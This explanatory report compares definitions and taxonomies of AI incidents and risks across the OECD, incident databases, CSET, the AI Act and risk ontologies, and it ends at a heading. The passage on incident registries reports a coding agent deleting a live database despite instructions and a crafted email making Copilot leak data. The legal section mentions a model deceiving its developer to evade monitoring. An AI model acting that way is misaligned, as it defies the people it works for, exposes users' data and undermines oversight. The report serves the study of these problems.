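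This list combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. If someone reads the options as a scale, an incident that could have killed a hundred people ranks below one that dented a car. Perset and Aranda had listed severity and "materialisation" (whether the harm happened) as separate dimensions, and using two items here would have been clearer. The type of harm is also mandatory, so anyone reporting a hazard has to say what harm it might have caused.

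The OECD also runs a monitor that collects cases from news reports. The 2025 framework calls it the AI Incidents Monitor, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds "Hazards" to the name. The new name is more accurate, and people who quote the monitor's totals should check whether they include hazards.

### One near miss under five definitions

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system played a part. An "issue" is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected.

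The database added "issue" as a category in 2022, when reports that didn't qualify as incidents were piling up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of an article about how slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems. The article described an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

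The current guide, from October 2026, counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't. Excluding that event makes sense for a record of failures, since the safeguard worked, but an engineer might well want to know how often a robot's last safeguard had to act. The OECD's 2024 definition has no such test, so the robot that shut itself down could still count as an AI hazard.

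The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also uses the word "issue", but defines it differently. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which it did not occur but had a reasonable probability of doing so. Near misses count as issues, so the cyclist's escape is an issue for CSET but an incident for the AI Incident Database, even though the database uses CSET's scheme to classify some of its incidents. CSET calls both events and issues "AI harm", so the term includes harm that never happened.

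AIAAIC leaves risks out of its harms taxonomy but includes potential harm in its definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". It excludes events that never become public and, read strictly, gradual processes such as the CV system's rejections. AIAAIC's repository also covers "controversies", and the CV system might fit better there.

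The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which providers of high-risk systems have to report. In the final text, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

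The European Commission's 2021 proposal also included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to the harms on its list, so it covered near misses. The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 left them out.

| Scheme | Classification of the cyclist's near miss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI hazard, perhaps a serious one | It could plausibly have led to injury or death |
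| CSET | Harm issue | Harm was imminent but did not occur |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | The cyclist prevented the harm, not the car |
| AIAAIC | Incident, if it becomes public | It could have caused harm |
| AI Act | Not a serious incident | It led to none of the four results |

(The last row applies only the Act's definition. Separate EU rules govern the safety of cars.)

The cyclist's case is fairly easy to classify because everyone can agree that the car didn't hurt anybody. Suppose instead the CV system rejects a woman, and a recruiter who happens to see her application reinstates her the next day. If the harm is lost income, this is a near miss. But if the rejection was unlawful discrimination, the harm has already happened, and the case is an incident under the OECD's definition.

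Perset and Aranda describe the OECD's definition of a serious incident as aligned with the AI Act's, but the OECD requires a "serious" violation of rights and the Act does not. A lesser violation may therefore be a serious incident under the Act alone. Hoffmann and Frase say that realised and potential harm are easier to tell apart when the harm is tangible, like a broken arm or lost income. For intangible harms, reasonable people often disagree about whether any harm occurred.

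### Should harm that never happened count?

Sidhu and colleagues treat the separation of actual from potential harm as an open problem. They distinguish definitions that require realised harm, including the OECD's and the AI Act's, from broader ones that also include potential harm. People who start from the same definition can still end up in different groups. They report that a 2025 CSET proposal for mandatory reporting builds on the OECD's definition but also uses "AI incident" for near misses.

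They are less concerned about the variety of taxonomies, since a database can use several at once to answer different questions. Differences between legal definitions cause more difficulty because they determine what companies must report. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody has been harmed. Under the AI Act's definition, the deception alone would not be a serious incident.

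The main argument for collecting near misses is that they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. Established high-risk industries monitor them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. However, reporting more events takes up companies' and regulators' time. Participants in the OECD's workshops also worried that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from coming forward, so that regulators would hear about fewer near misses.

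*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the level of "risk materialization" as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. A database can include both near misses and events that caused harm, as long as every record states whether harm occurred.

### When are repeated failures one incident?

Sidhu and colleagues also ask when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm from one model that affects many people or runs in many places, but they don't propose an answer. The CV system could count as one incident if each faulty system is counted, 40 if each woman who lost income is counted, or 100 if everyone it wrongly rejected is counted. If 5,000 employers used the same software, the total could be one, 5,000 or far more.

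The AI Incident Database groups news reports about one event into a single incident, along with any later lawsuit or regulator's notice about it. A separate event can be a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 because they expected generative models to sharply increase the number of incidents.

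The rules for coordinated campaigns are looser. If a group uses AI-generated videos to spread false claims about candidates in several countries, Atherton and McGregor would allow one incident for the whole campaign. They would also allow another for a single video if it has its own date, victim or consequences and is worth finding separately. This helps people search the database, but anyone adding up the incidents would count that video twice.

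The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so someone can group repeated failures, but it gives no rule for when to do so. If the defective cars missed 300 stop signs in a year, a safety engineer would have one hazard to fix, while someone applying the OECD's definition could report one hazard or 300.

### How the rules change the totals

The simplest choice is whether to count incidents or the reports about them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026. Counting reports makes the total about four times as large and gives more weight to events that attract a lot of press coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a similar ratio, with over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports.

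The share of records that involve realised harm also depends on which cases a database counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers failures involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. It started with 602 candidate cases and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Somebody suffered a real consequence in 184 of these, or 38%. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the share was 24%.

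Including security researchers' work makes an even larger difference. Of the 487 records, 285 are responsibly disclosed weaknesses or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only five of these involved realised harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them (89%) involved realised harm.

In one of the records, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper's title called the attack a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The AI Incident Database would normally class such a demonstration as an issue, and under the OECD's definitions it could be a hazard.

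The registry therefore contains either 487 or 184 AI agent incidents, depending on the definition. Kumar and colleagues warn that neither figure measures how often agents fail, because the registry has no data on how many agents are in use. The percentages also depend on where the cases come from. In the group of 336 records, leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 40%.

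Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC's repository both showed a steep rise in incidents, but that their totals differed substantially. They thought this was probably because the databases defined harm and collected cases differently, but they did not estimate how much each difference contributed. Applying one database's definition to the other's cases would be a good way to estimate this.

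## What errors follow when mismatched lists are combined?

When people merge, score or compare lists that contain different kinds of entries, they can count one danger several times, find gaps that aren't there, or overstate the chance of harm. Simple arithmetic proves that these errors are possible, but there is less evidence that people make them. The clearest evidence comes from a study of AI developers, in which the share of risks classed as bias and toxicity rose from 44% to over 62% when the researchers used a different set of categories.

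### Counting one pathway as four risks

An analyst merges two frameworks for hiring software, both invented for this example. Framework A lists two harms, "loss of income" and "psychological distress". Framework B lists two causes, "unrepresentative training data" and "biased scoring". The analyst looks for duplicates, finds none because no two entries mean the same thing, and reports four risks. But all four could describe what happened to one applicant in the CV case. The unrepresentative data led to biased scores, the system rejected her, she lost income, and the loss caused her distress.

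The analyst is right to keep all four entries, because they can call for different remedies, such as better data or support for the applicant. But counting them as four separate things that could go wrong is a mistake. Another framework might cover the whole pathway with one entry, "discriminatory hiring", so the total depends partly on how finely each author divides a pathway.

Ordinary methods of removing duplicates don't solve this. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They first used software to remove risks with similar wording and meaning, which left 3,588. They then removed more duplicates by hand within each subcategory of the MIT taxonomy, which left 2,863. This is a sensible way to catch restatements, but a cause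 and a harm from the same pathway use different words and often belong to different subcategories, so both would stay on the list.

Published totals are therefore probably higher than the number of separate dangers, but nobody knows by how much. The AI Risk Repository, for instance, does not record which of its 1,725 entries belong to the same pathway.

### Finding gaps that aren't there

Coverage scores become misleading for the same reason. If a reviewer uses Framework A's two harms as a checklist, Framework B covers neither and scores 0%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that its author never considered how biased hiring software affects people. A also scores 0% if B is the checklist. A third framework whose only entry is "loss of income" would score 50% on the first checklist, even if it didn't explain how AI might cause the loss.

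In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, then tested how well it covered MIT's 24 subdomains. The taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. Six of the eight partly covered subdomains are conditions that could lead to harm, including governance failure, competition between developers and dangerous capabilities. Reddit users mostly describe what has happened to them or what they fear, so a taxonomy based on their posts could easily be weak on conditions they never see.

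Rowe and colleagues explain the gaps differently: Reddit users write about everyday interactions, so the missing topics were too rare in the posts to get their own categories. This fits some of the results better, because their taxonomy fully covers security vulnerabilities, which are conditions, but misses environmental harm. Both explanations may be partly right, and the coverage score alone can't show how much each contributes.

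One precaution is to check a framework against a list organised in the same way. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) looked for gaps in their taxonomy for auditors by comparing it with NIST's 12 risk areas for generative AI, partly because both are organised by what can go wrong. Their taxonomy directly covered seven areas, partly covered four and missed one, intellectual property. A Chinese government framework organises risks by source, so they matched it to their taxonomy only at the level of broad categories.

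### Adding probabilities along one pathway

Suppose an employer has not examined its hiring records. It thinks there is a 0.2 probability that they are badly skewed, and a 0.5 probability that an applicant will lose income if they are. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the loss can happen only through skewed records.) The probability of the harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cause}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

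An analyst might merge a list of causes with a list of harms, then add the probability of "skewed records" (0.2) to that of "lost income" (0.1) to get a total risk of 0.3. That is three times the probability of harm, because only lost income is a harm. The 0.3 is the average number of the two entries that will occur. If the analyst also assigns a loss of €10,000 to each entry, the expected loss comes to €3,000 instead of €1,000.

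The usual correction for overlapping events doesn't fix this. It treats the cause and the harm as independent, which gives a probability of $1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.1) = 0.28$ that at least one occurs. But the harm never occurs without the cause, so the true probability is 0.2, which is still twice the probability of harm.

Separate entries can also make a bad combination look less likely than it is. Suppose that skewed records would lead to a lawsuit with a probability of 0.3, which gives the lawsuit an overall probability of 0.06. Skewed records can cause both the lost income and the lawsuit, so if the two are otherwise independent, the probability of both is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. An analyst who treats them as unrelated would calculate 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, one-fifth of the correct figure.

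*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests Bayesian networks for pathways linked in this way. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so the analyst enters a shared cause only once. These probabilities are hard to estimate. Touzet and colleagues point out that historical data on AI risks are lacking, close-to-realistic tests are impractical, and the dependence between steps is hard to model. Even without good numbers, an analyst can avoid adding the risk of a cause to the risk of its effect.

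Hillson (2000), in *Project risks*, warns against a related mistake in project management, listing causes as risks. Hillson argues that causes are facts about a project, so anyone who lists them as risks has to give them a probability of 100% and will rank them above events that only might happen. In the original CV case, the hiring records include few women, so that entry would rank above a 0.04 chance of lost income. Hillson recommends writing each risk as a sentence in three parts: because of a definite cause, an uncertain event may occur, which would lead to an effect.

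Hillson calls this confusion the most common error in identifying risks, and *Top 10 mistakes made in managing project risks* also lists it. Both sources draw on professional experience, and neither is about AI. They make it plausible that AI risk registers contain the same error, but they don't document a case.

### What should a tester measure?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most taxonomies mix risks, mechanisms and causes, which makes it hard for a tester to tell what to measure. In their usage, a risk is an abstract harm, such as worse outcomes for a protected group. A mechanism is a concrete way the risk shows up, such as a service that works less well for some groups. A cause is something like unrepresentative training data.

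A tester needs the risk to know which outcomes to measure, the mechanisms to know where to look for them, and the causes to know what to recommend afterwards. If a list mixes "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity", the tester has to work out which is which before designing a test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues support the claim about "most taxonomies" with examples like these, not with a count.

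Their remedy is to list only risks as entries and give each one a separate field for its mechanisms, so that testers can design a test for each mechanism. Their main example is the leakage of personal information, which has three mechanisms in the version of the taxonomy they tested. A model can disclose data that somebody entered earlier in the same session, repeat data it memorised in training, or pass one customer's data to another.

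For the first mechanism, Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for an early version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and counted how often it revealed them. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale with a maximum of 5. They base the overall grade on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how sharply disclosures increased as examples were added.

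Separating the mechanisms also allows a different threshold for each. Disclosure gets the top severity when data leaks in 60% of trials, and memorisation at 30%. A model that leaked data in 40% of trials on both tests would get the top severity only for memorisation. A tester whose list had a single entry for "privacy leaks" might well have pooled the two results.

They justify the stricter threshold by saying that users have some awareness of the data they enter, but no awareness of what a model has memorised. This reasoning holds only if people enter their own data. Some of the Reddit users whom Rowe and colleagues studied were worried about medical professionals and others putting people's sensitive information into AI tools without consent.

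Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran the whole procedure, but only on public benchmark data in two areas, privacy and bias. This shows that they can turn a named risk into a grade, although they call the severity thresholds a first attempt. They didn't compare testers who used their taxonomy with testers who used a mixed list, so they have a good argument, but no direct evidence, that mixed lists lead to worse tests.

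The authors also disclose a commercial interest. All three are affiliated with Eticas, which sells AI audits. Eticas publishes 32 of the taxonomy's 70 risks and keeps the mechanisms private except in worked examples, so outsiders can't check most of the separation.

The published parts suggest the separation is incomplete. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call unrepresentative training data a cause, and in the next sentence call "dataset bias" a mechanism. Their taxonomy has one top-level category for bias and another for governance, which covers problems such as poor accountability and documentation. Yet they say real systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before release, which makes poor governance a cause of bias. An audit of the CV system would therefore grade the harm and one of its causes as parallel categories.

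Independent researchers have found a related problem in existing tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity. The researchers object that people treat pass-or-fail scores as measures of harm, although halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage the model does.

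Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, about seven times as many. By their formula, the difference in actual use is about 800-fold, because users ask for sexual content much more often. Their table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The formula estimates only how often people receive a bad answer, not how often one harms them.

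Safety benchmarks for AI agents also reach contradictory conclusions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to differences in which risks the benchmarks cover and how they measure them. When both differ, it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from the list of risks.

### Comparing developers' risks with incidents

Rao and colleagues built their catalog to find out whether developers and researchers worry about what actually goes wrong. They took developers' risks from the model cards, 967 risks identified by researchers from the AI Risk Repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They compared how the entries from each source divide among MIT's seven domains. Four of the domains show the differences between all three sources.

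| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxicity (44%) and system failures (37%), which make up 27% and 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation.

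The choice of categories affects the results. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks with a taxonomy from Google DeepMind that has no category for system failures. They put the risks that no longer fitted anywhere under representation and toxicity, whose share came to over 62%. The developers' statements hadn't changed, but anyone who saw only the second result would think that developers were even more preoccupied with bias, when many of those entries were about software that doesn't work well. Rao and colleagues report this and use the MIT categories for their main findings.

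The definitions of risk and harm may also matter. Rao and colleagues define risk as the chance of harm, and harm as a risk that has caused damage. But when they had a language model extract risks from the cards, they told it to write short statements with a verb and an object, and to leave out "potentially". This produces entries such as "underperforms on non-English languages", which give no likelihood, victim or consequence. Safety engineers would call most such entries hazards. The incident reports, by contrast, describe specific uses and the people harmed.

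One developer's entry is "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues observe that this could lead to deepfake scams, which count as malicious use when they appear in the incident database. The developer listed a capability, whereas the news report described the harm that followed from it. A developer who listed every capability a fraudster might want, but never mentioned fraud, could therefore appear to have overlooked malicious use. It isn't clear how many entries are like this, so an effect on the 4% figure is plausible but unproven.

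The comparison also treats a list of kinds of risk as if it were a forecast of events. Suppose a researcher lists ten risks, including fraud, and half of next year's incidents are frauds. The researcher did not overlook fraud, even though it was only 10% of the list. Rao and colleagues accept similar reasoning for socioeconomic and environmental harm, where researchers' share is much higher than the share of incidents. They call this attention forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They don't apply the same reasoning when the researchers' share is lower.

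Labelling errors could account for part of the smaller gaps. People labelled the researchers' risks, while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested their model on the researchers' risks, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It put 32 risks under malicious use that people had placed elsewhere, or about 3% of the 967. The gap between researchers and incidents in that domain is only five percentage points, so it is weak evidence of a blind spot. The gap for developers, 4% against 22%, is much too large for labelling errors to explain, and developers may well neglect misuse.

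Rao and colleagues recommend a standard format for reporting risks that includes at least the situation in which harm might occur. An entry such as "Outputs realistic faces" would then have to include a user and a use, which would make it much easier to compare with an incident.

### "Risk management" in 13 documents

Lists of measures for reducing AI risk also use terms inconsistently. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 such measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. All 13 documents refer to "risk management", but they define it differently. The definitions usually include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some also emphasise governance (an organisation's rules and culture), and others emphasise monitoring a system once people are using it.

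The company that sells the CV system could finish its risk management before the first sale if the definition leaves out monitoring, but would have to keep checking whom the system rejects if the definition includes it. Two companies using different definitions could truthfully report that they practise risk management, and a regulator would learn little from comparing their answers. Saeri and colleagues show that the definitions differ, but they don't report a case in which this misled a regulator. They cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice in the survey.

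Their own count also depends on definitions. They classify 125 of the 831 measures as risk management, but put risk disclosure and monitoring after release under separate headings, which some of the documents would count as risk management. They acknowledge that their taxonomy could reproduce confusions in the literature. The number of measures also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Two of the 13 documents, from NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%.

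## What controlled vocabularies have been proposed?

A controlled vocabulary is an agreed list of terms, each with one fixed definition. The simplest proposals for AI risk split a mixed list into a list of harms and a list of their sources. More detailed proposals also record how the entries connect, some in a form that software can search. Deciding where an entry belongs is the hard part, because bias or a lack of transparency can be a cause in one situation and a result in another.

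### Separate lists for harms and sources

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues things that can go wrong with general-purpose AI models and measures for managing them. It is for people who draft standards, and it is in the public domain so that anyone can copy its text into a standard.

In an appendix, they object that the AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies "are not cleanly separated by cause and effect". Their example is the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, because a failure can cause harm. They were writing about the repository's first version, but the objection also applies to the 2026 version, which lists lack of transparency alongside environmental harm. Neither version fits the description by Golpayegani and colleagues, who say that the Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by source and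 the Domain Taxonomy focuses on consequences and impacts, though that division would be useful.

Gipiškis and colleagues take their definition of risk from the AI Act. They define a harm as "a negative event or negative social development" that brings damage or loss to people, property and the environment, and a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Sources therefore come before harms in the causal chain, and they classify the two in separate taxonomies.

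The taxonomy of harms has two branches. Direct harms result from what an AI system produces or does, and include hateful content, fraud and discrimination. Negative externalities are mostly side effects of building and running AI, such as the environmental damage from making chips and powering data centres.

The taxonomy of sources is a set of five questions:

- Was the risk intentional?
- Did a human, an AI system or both trigger it?
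- Did one part fail, or did several parts interact badly?
- Does the problem come from something the AI can do, or from something it does poorly?
- Did the risk emerge before or after deployment?

The third question has no equivalent in the Causal Taxonomy. Gipiškis and colleagues illustrate it with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms that were each working as intended interacted and helped cause a brief collapse of the American stock market. The fourth question leads to a more detailed list of technical failures, including biased training data.

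In the CV case, the harm is "discrimination and bias". The source is a technical inadequacy caused by biased training data. It is unintentional, involves both people and software, and is a single failure that emerged before deployment. This description is more informative than the Causal Taxonomy's, which does not record the source itself.

Bias is hard to place in most frameworks, but this scheme handles it well. It puts "biased training data" on one list and "discrimination and bias" on the other, so readers can tell which one a writer means.

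Gipiškis and colleagues list cyberattacks as a security harm, although a failed attack may damage nothing. Their definition partly explains this, because it counts a negative event as a harm if the event entails damage, so their list of harms contains both events and the losses that follow from them.

Lack of transparency is in neither taxonomy. Gipiškis and colleagues mention it only as a reason it may be hard to tell which technical failure caused a risk. Someone could still answer the five questions about it (unintentional, human, before deployment and so on), but many other sources of risk would get the same answers. The technical failures on the list concern data and training, so none of them fits a system that works well but that nobody can inspect.

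The catalogue does not follow the split. Its items are either risk sources or risk management measures, yet one chapter, "Impacts of AI", has headings for privacy, bias and the environment. Gipiškis and colleagues say they chose the chapters by theme and did not intend them as a taxonomy. They conclude that there is no obviously best way to organise such a list, and that completeness matters more. That is reasonable for a checklist, but an analyst who wants to add up the entries also needs to know which entries cause others.

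### A pathway for each risk

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025), who also worked on the catalogue, supplies those connections for six large-scale risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each risk as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence, and draws a flowchart of the steps between them.

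For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is that they displace human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In the scenario behind the flowchart, businesses and others widely adopt capable systems, and people lose jobs that can support them and eventually cannot afford their basic needs.

Setting out the steps shows where somebody could intervene. Few people would want to remove this hazard, because general capability makes the systems useful. Chin therefore puts most of the precautions later in the pathway, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose work. But for a biological weapon, a developer could also act at the start by limiting what the model can do.

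In this scenario, Chin's pathway treats job losses as the event that leads to a larger harm, the loss of autonomy, so an analyst should not count the two as separate dangers. The AI Risk Repository instead lists job losses as a type of risk in their own right, and they certainly harm the people who lose their jobs.

Three labels are not enough for every risk. In the environmental pathway, energy-hungry data centres increase the use of carbon-intensive power, which harms the environment. Chin points out that no single event triggers this harm because it builds up continuously. For geopolitical conflict, the entry under "event" is that almost any event could start it. The scheme works best when something happens at an identifiable moment, such as the release of a pathogen.

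Chin acknowledges that the choice of hazard is partly subjective, and often picks a model's capabilities as the hazard because people can use them for good or ill. The pathways don't include probabilities, and each shows only one scenario.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional and whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failures. For gradual loss of control, two of the seven differ between the main text and the summary table. The text labels competency and order (whether the harm is direct or knock-on) "variable", while the table labels them "competent" and "first-order". This is probably an editing slip, but it shows how easily one person can label the same risk in two ways.

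### The AI Risk Ontology

An ontology is a controlled vocabulary that also states how its terms relate, in a form computers can read. It stores information as short statements with three parts, such as "the CV system – has risk – wrongful rejection". If companies use the same terms and relations, software can combine their statements and search them together.

Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) to help companies document risks under the AI Act. It has 56 classes (kinds of thing, such as "AI system" or "hazard"), 61 relations between things, and three properties for plain data, such as dates. Their 2026 paper and the online documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, give the main definitions, most of which come from ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management.

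| Term | Meaning in AIRO | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm, expressed through its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity | New |
| Risk source | An element with the potential to give rise to risk | ISO 31073 |
| Hazard | A source of potential harm; one kind of risk source | ISO 31073 |
| Threat | A potential source of danger, harm or another undesirable outcome; one kind of risk source | ISO 31073 |
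| Vulnerability | Properties of something that make it susceptible to a risk source | ISO 31073, modified |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of a risk, affecting objectives | ISO 31073, modified |
| Impact | The outcome of a consequence for individuals, groups, society or the environment | New |

The new definition of risk keeps the uncertainty in ISO's definition but, like the AI Act's, covers only harmful effects. Users can attach likelihood and severity to a pathway separately, so they don't have to multiply them into a single score.

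Separating "impact" from "consequence" addresses the Joint Research Centre's complaint that ISO's standards put organisations' objectives first. In the CV case, the employer's loss of a good candidate is a consequence, and the woman's loss of income is an impact. Someone could therefore search for harm to people separately from problems for the company.

By definition, a consequence is a direct outcome, and an impact is the outcome of a consequence and therefore indirect. The documentation partly undoes this distinction by making impact a subclass of consequence, which contradicts the definitions because every impact is then also a consequence. The choice may be practical, since it lets a user link one impact to another, such as lost income to distress.

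The difference between a hazard and a threat is even less clear. A hazard is a source of potential harm, and a threat is a potential source of harm, danger or something else undesirable. Neither definition mentions an attacker or an intention. The skewed hiring records fit both definitions, and so would a contractor who tampered with them. Someone from a security background would probably use "threat" only for the contractor, but the definition doesn't require this.

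The documentation has no class for events or harm. Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk" when they adapted ISO's definition of consequence, so the risk takes the event's place in the pathway. In the CV case, the wrongful rejection would therefore be the risk.

### The Vocabulary of AI Risks

AIRO is a framework with almost no content. It has a class for risk sources, for instance, but no list of them. The lists are in its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which has 402 classes.

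Golpayegani and colleagues originally kept the main concepts and the lists in one file, but separated them because the lists kept changing while the main concepts hardly did. They worked through seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024 and made only small changes to AIRO, mostly to definitions taken from the Act.

Only 53 of VAIR's 402 classes are risk sources (44), consequences (four) or impacts (five), so it covers how things go wrong in much more detail than what happens to people. Many of the other classes describe the AI system and its uses, including 118 possible purposes.

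*VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, lists terms for describing an AI system and its risks. An employer's CV-filtering system would have the purpose "job application filtering" in the domain "employment". The risk source would be "unrepresentative training data" and the consequence "bias". VAIR's five impacts are over-reliance, physical injury, psychological harm, distorted behaviour and a general category for effects on wellbeing. None of them is loss of income, so the employer would have to add a term for it. VAIR permits this, but two employers might add different terms for the same loss.

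Some of VAIR's classifications are debatable. "Low accuracy" is a risk source, whereas "degraded accuracy" is a consequence. This distinction makes sense if the first term describes a system as built and the second describes a later decline, but an annotator who finds that a system often makes mistakes may not know which term applies. The employer's failure to have anyone check rejected CVs would probably be "insufficient human oversight measure", which is a risk source in VAIR but a vulnerability on the risk pathway used for the CV case.

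Over-reliance is an odd thing to classify as an impact. Golpayegani and colleagues encode the case of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Police officers could raise its score, but in most cases they accepted it despite warning signs, and a victim with a low score might not get protection. The harm was any assault that followed, and the officers' over-reliance was a weakness in the safeguards against it.

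### An exam-proctoring tool, step by step

The paper's most detailed example is Proctify, an invented but realistic tool for online exams. It analyses a student's webcam video for head position, gaze direction and other features. If a model then classifies any behaviour, such as looking away from the screen, as suspicious, the tool alerts an instructor, who decides what to do.

The excerpt of the encoding in the paper describes the system, one risk and one control. It does not include the risk's source, consequence or impact, although AIRO has relations for all three. The last three rows of the table illustrate how someone could complete the pathway with VAIR's terms.

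| Step | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Proctify is an AI system; its domain is education; its purpose is detecting prohibited behaviour during a test | Paper |
| People | A university deploys it, an instructor uses it, and students and others in the room are its subjects | Paper |
| Technology | It uses deep learning, takes in facial video and produces an alarm | Paper |
| Risk | It has the risk "inaccuracy risk for darker skin" | Paper |
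| Control | It has the control "bias testing" | Paper |
| Source | Unrepresentative training data is a source of that risk | Illustration |
| Consequence | The risk has the consequence "bias" | Illustration |
| Impact | The bias has the impact "psychological harm" on students | Illustration |

A query is a pattern with blanks that the software fills in. A regulator with files like this for 500 systems could search for every system that analyses students' faces, or every system with a risk but no control. It could also follow the relations from one end of a pathway to the other to find which groups of people face psychological harm because of unrepresentative data. If the files were ordinary documents, someone would have to read all 500 to answer these questions.

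VAIR's hierarchy puts "unrepresentative", "biased" and "incomplete" training data under one broader term for training-data problems. A search for the broader term can find all three, so it doesn't matter much which one each company chose. But the hierarchy doesn't help if a company records only the consequence, "bias", and not its source.

In the printed excerpt, the control is attached to Proctify as a whole. This causes no confusion when the system has one risk. If it had ten, a query could show that the provider tests for bias but not which of the ten risks the testing is meant to reduce. AIRO allows controls on individual sources, risks, consequences and impacts, so a more careful encoding could avoid this problem.

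Software can also use the statements to check whether a system is likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Golpayegani and colleagues reduce the Act's list of high-risk uses to combinations of five facts, including the system's domain and purpose. Proctify probably counts as high-risk because the list covers tools that watch for cheating in tests. However, one of the five facts is the system's user in the paper but its deployer in the online documentation. Proctify's user is the instructor and its deployer is the university, so a rule that looks for the wrong one could miss a high-risk system.

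### The merger with a privacy vocabulary

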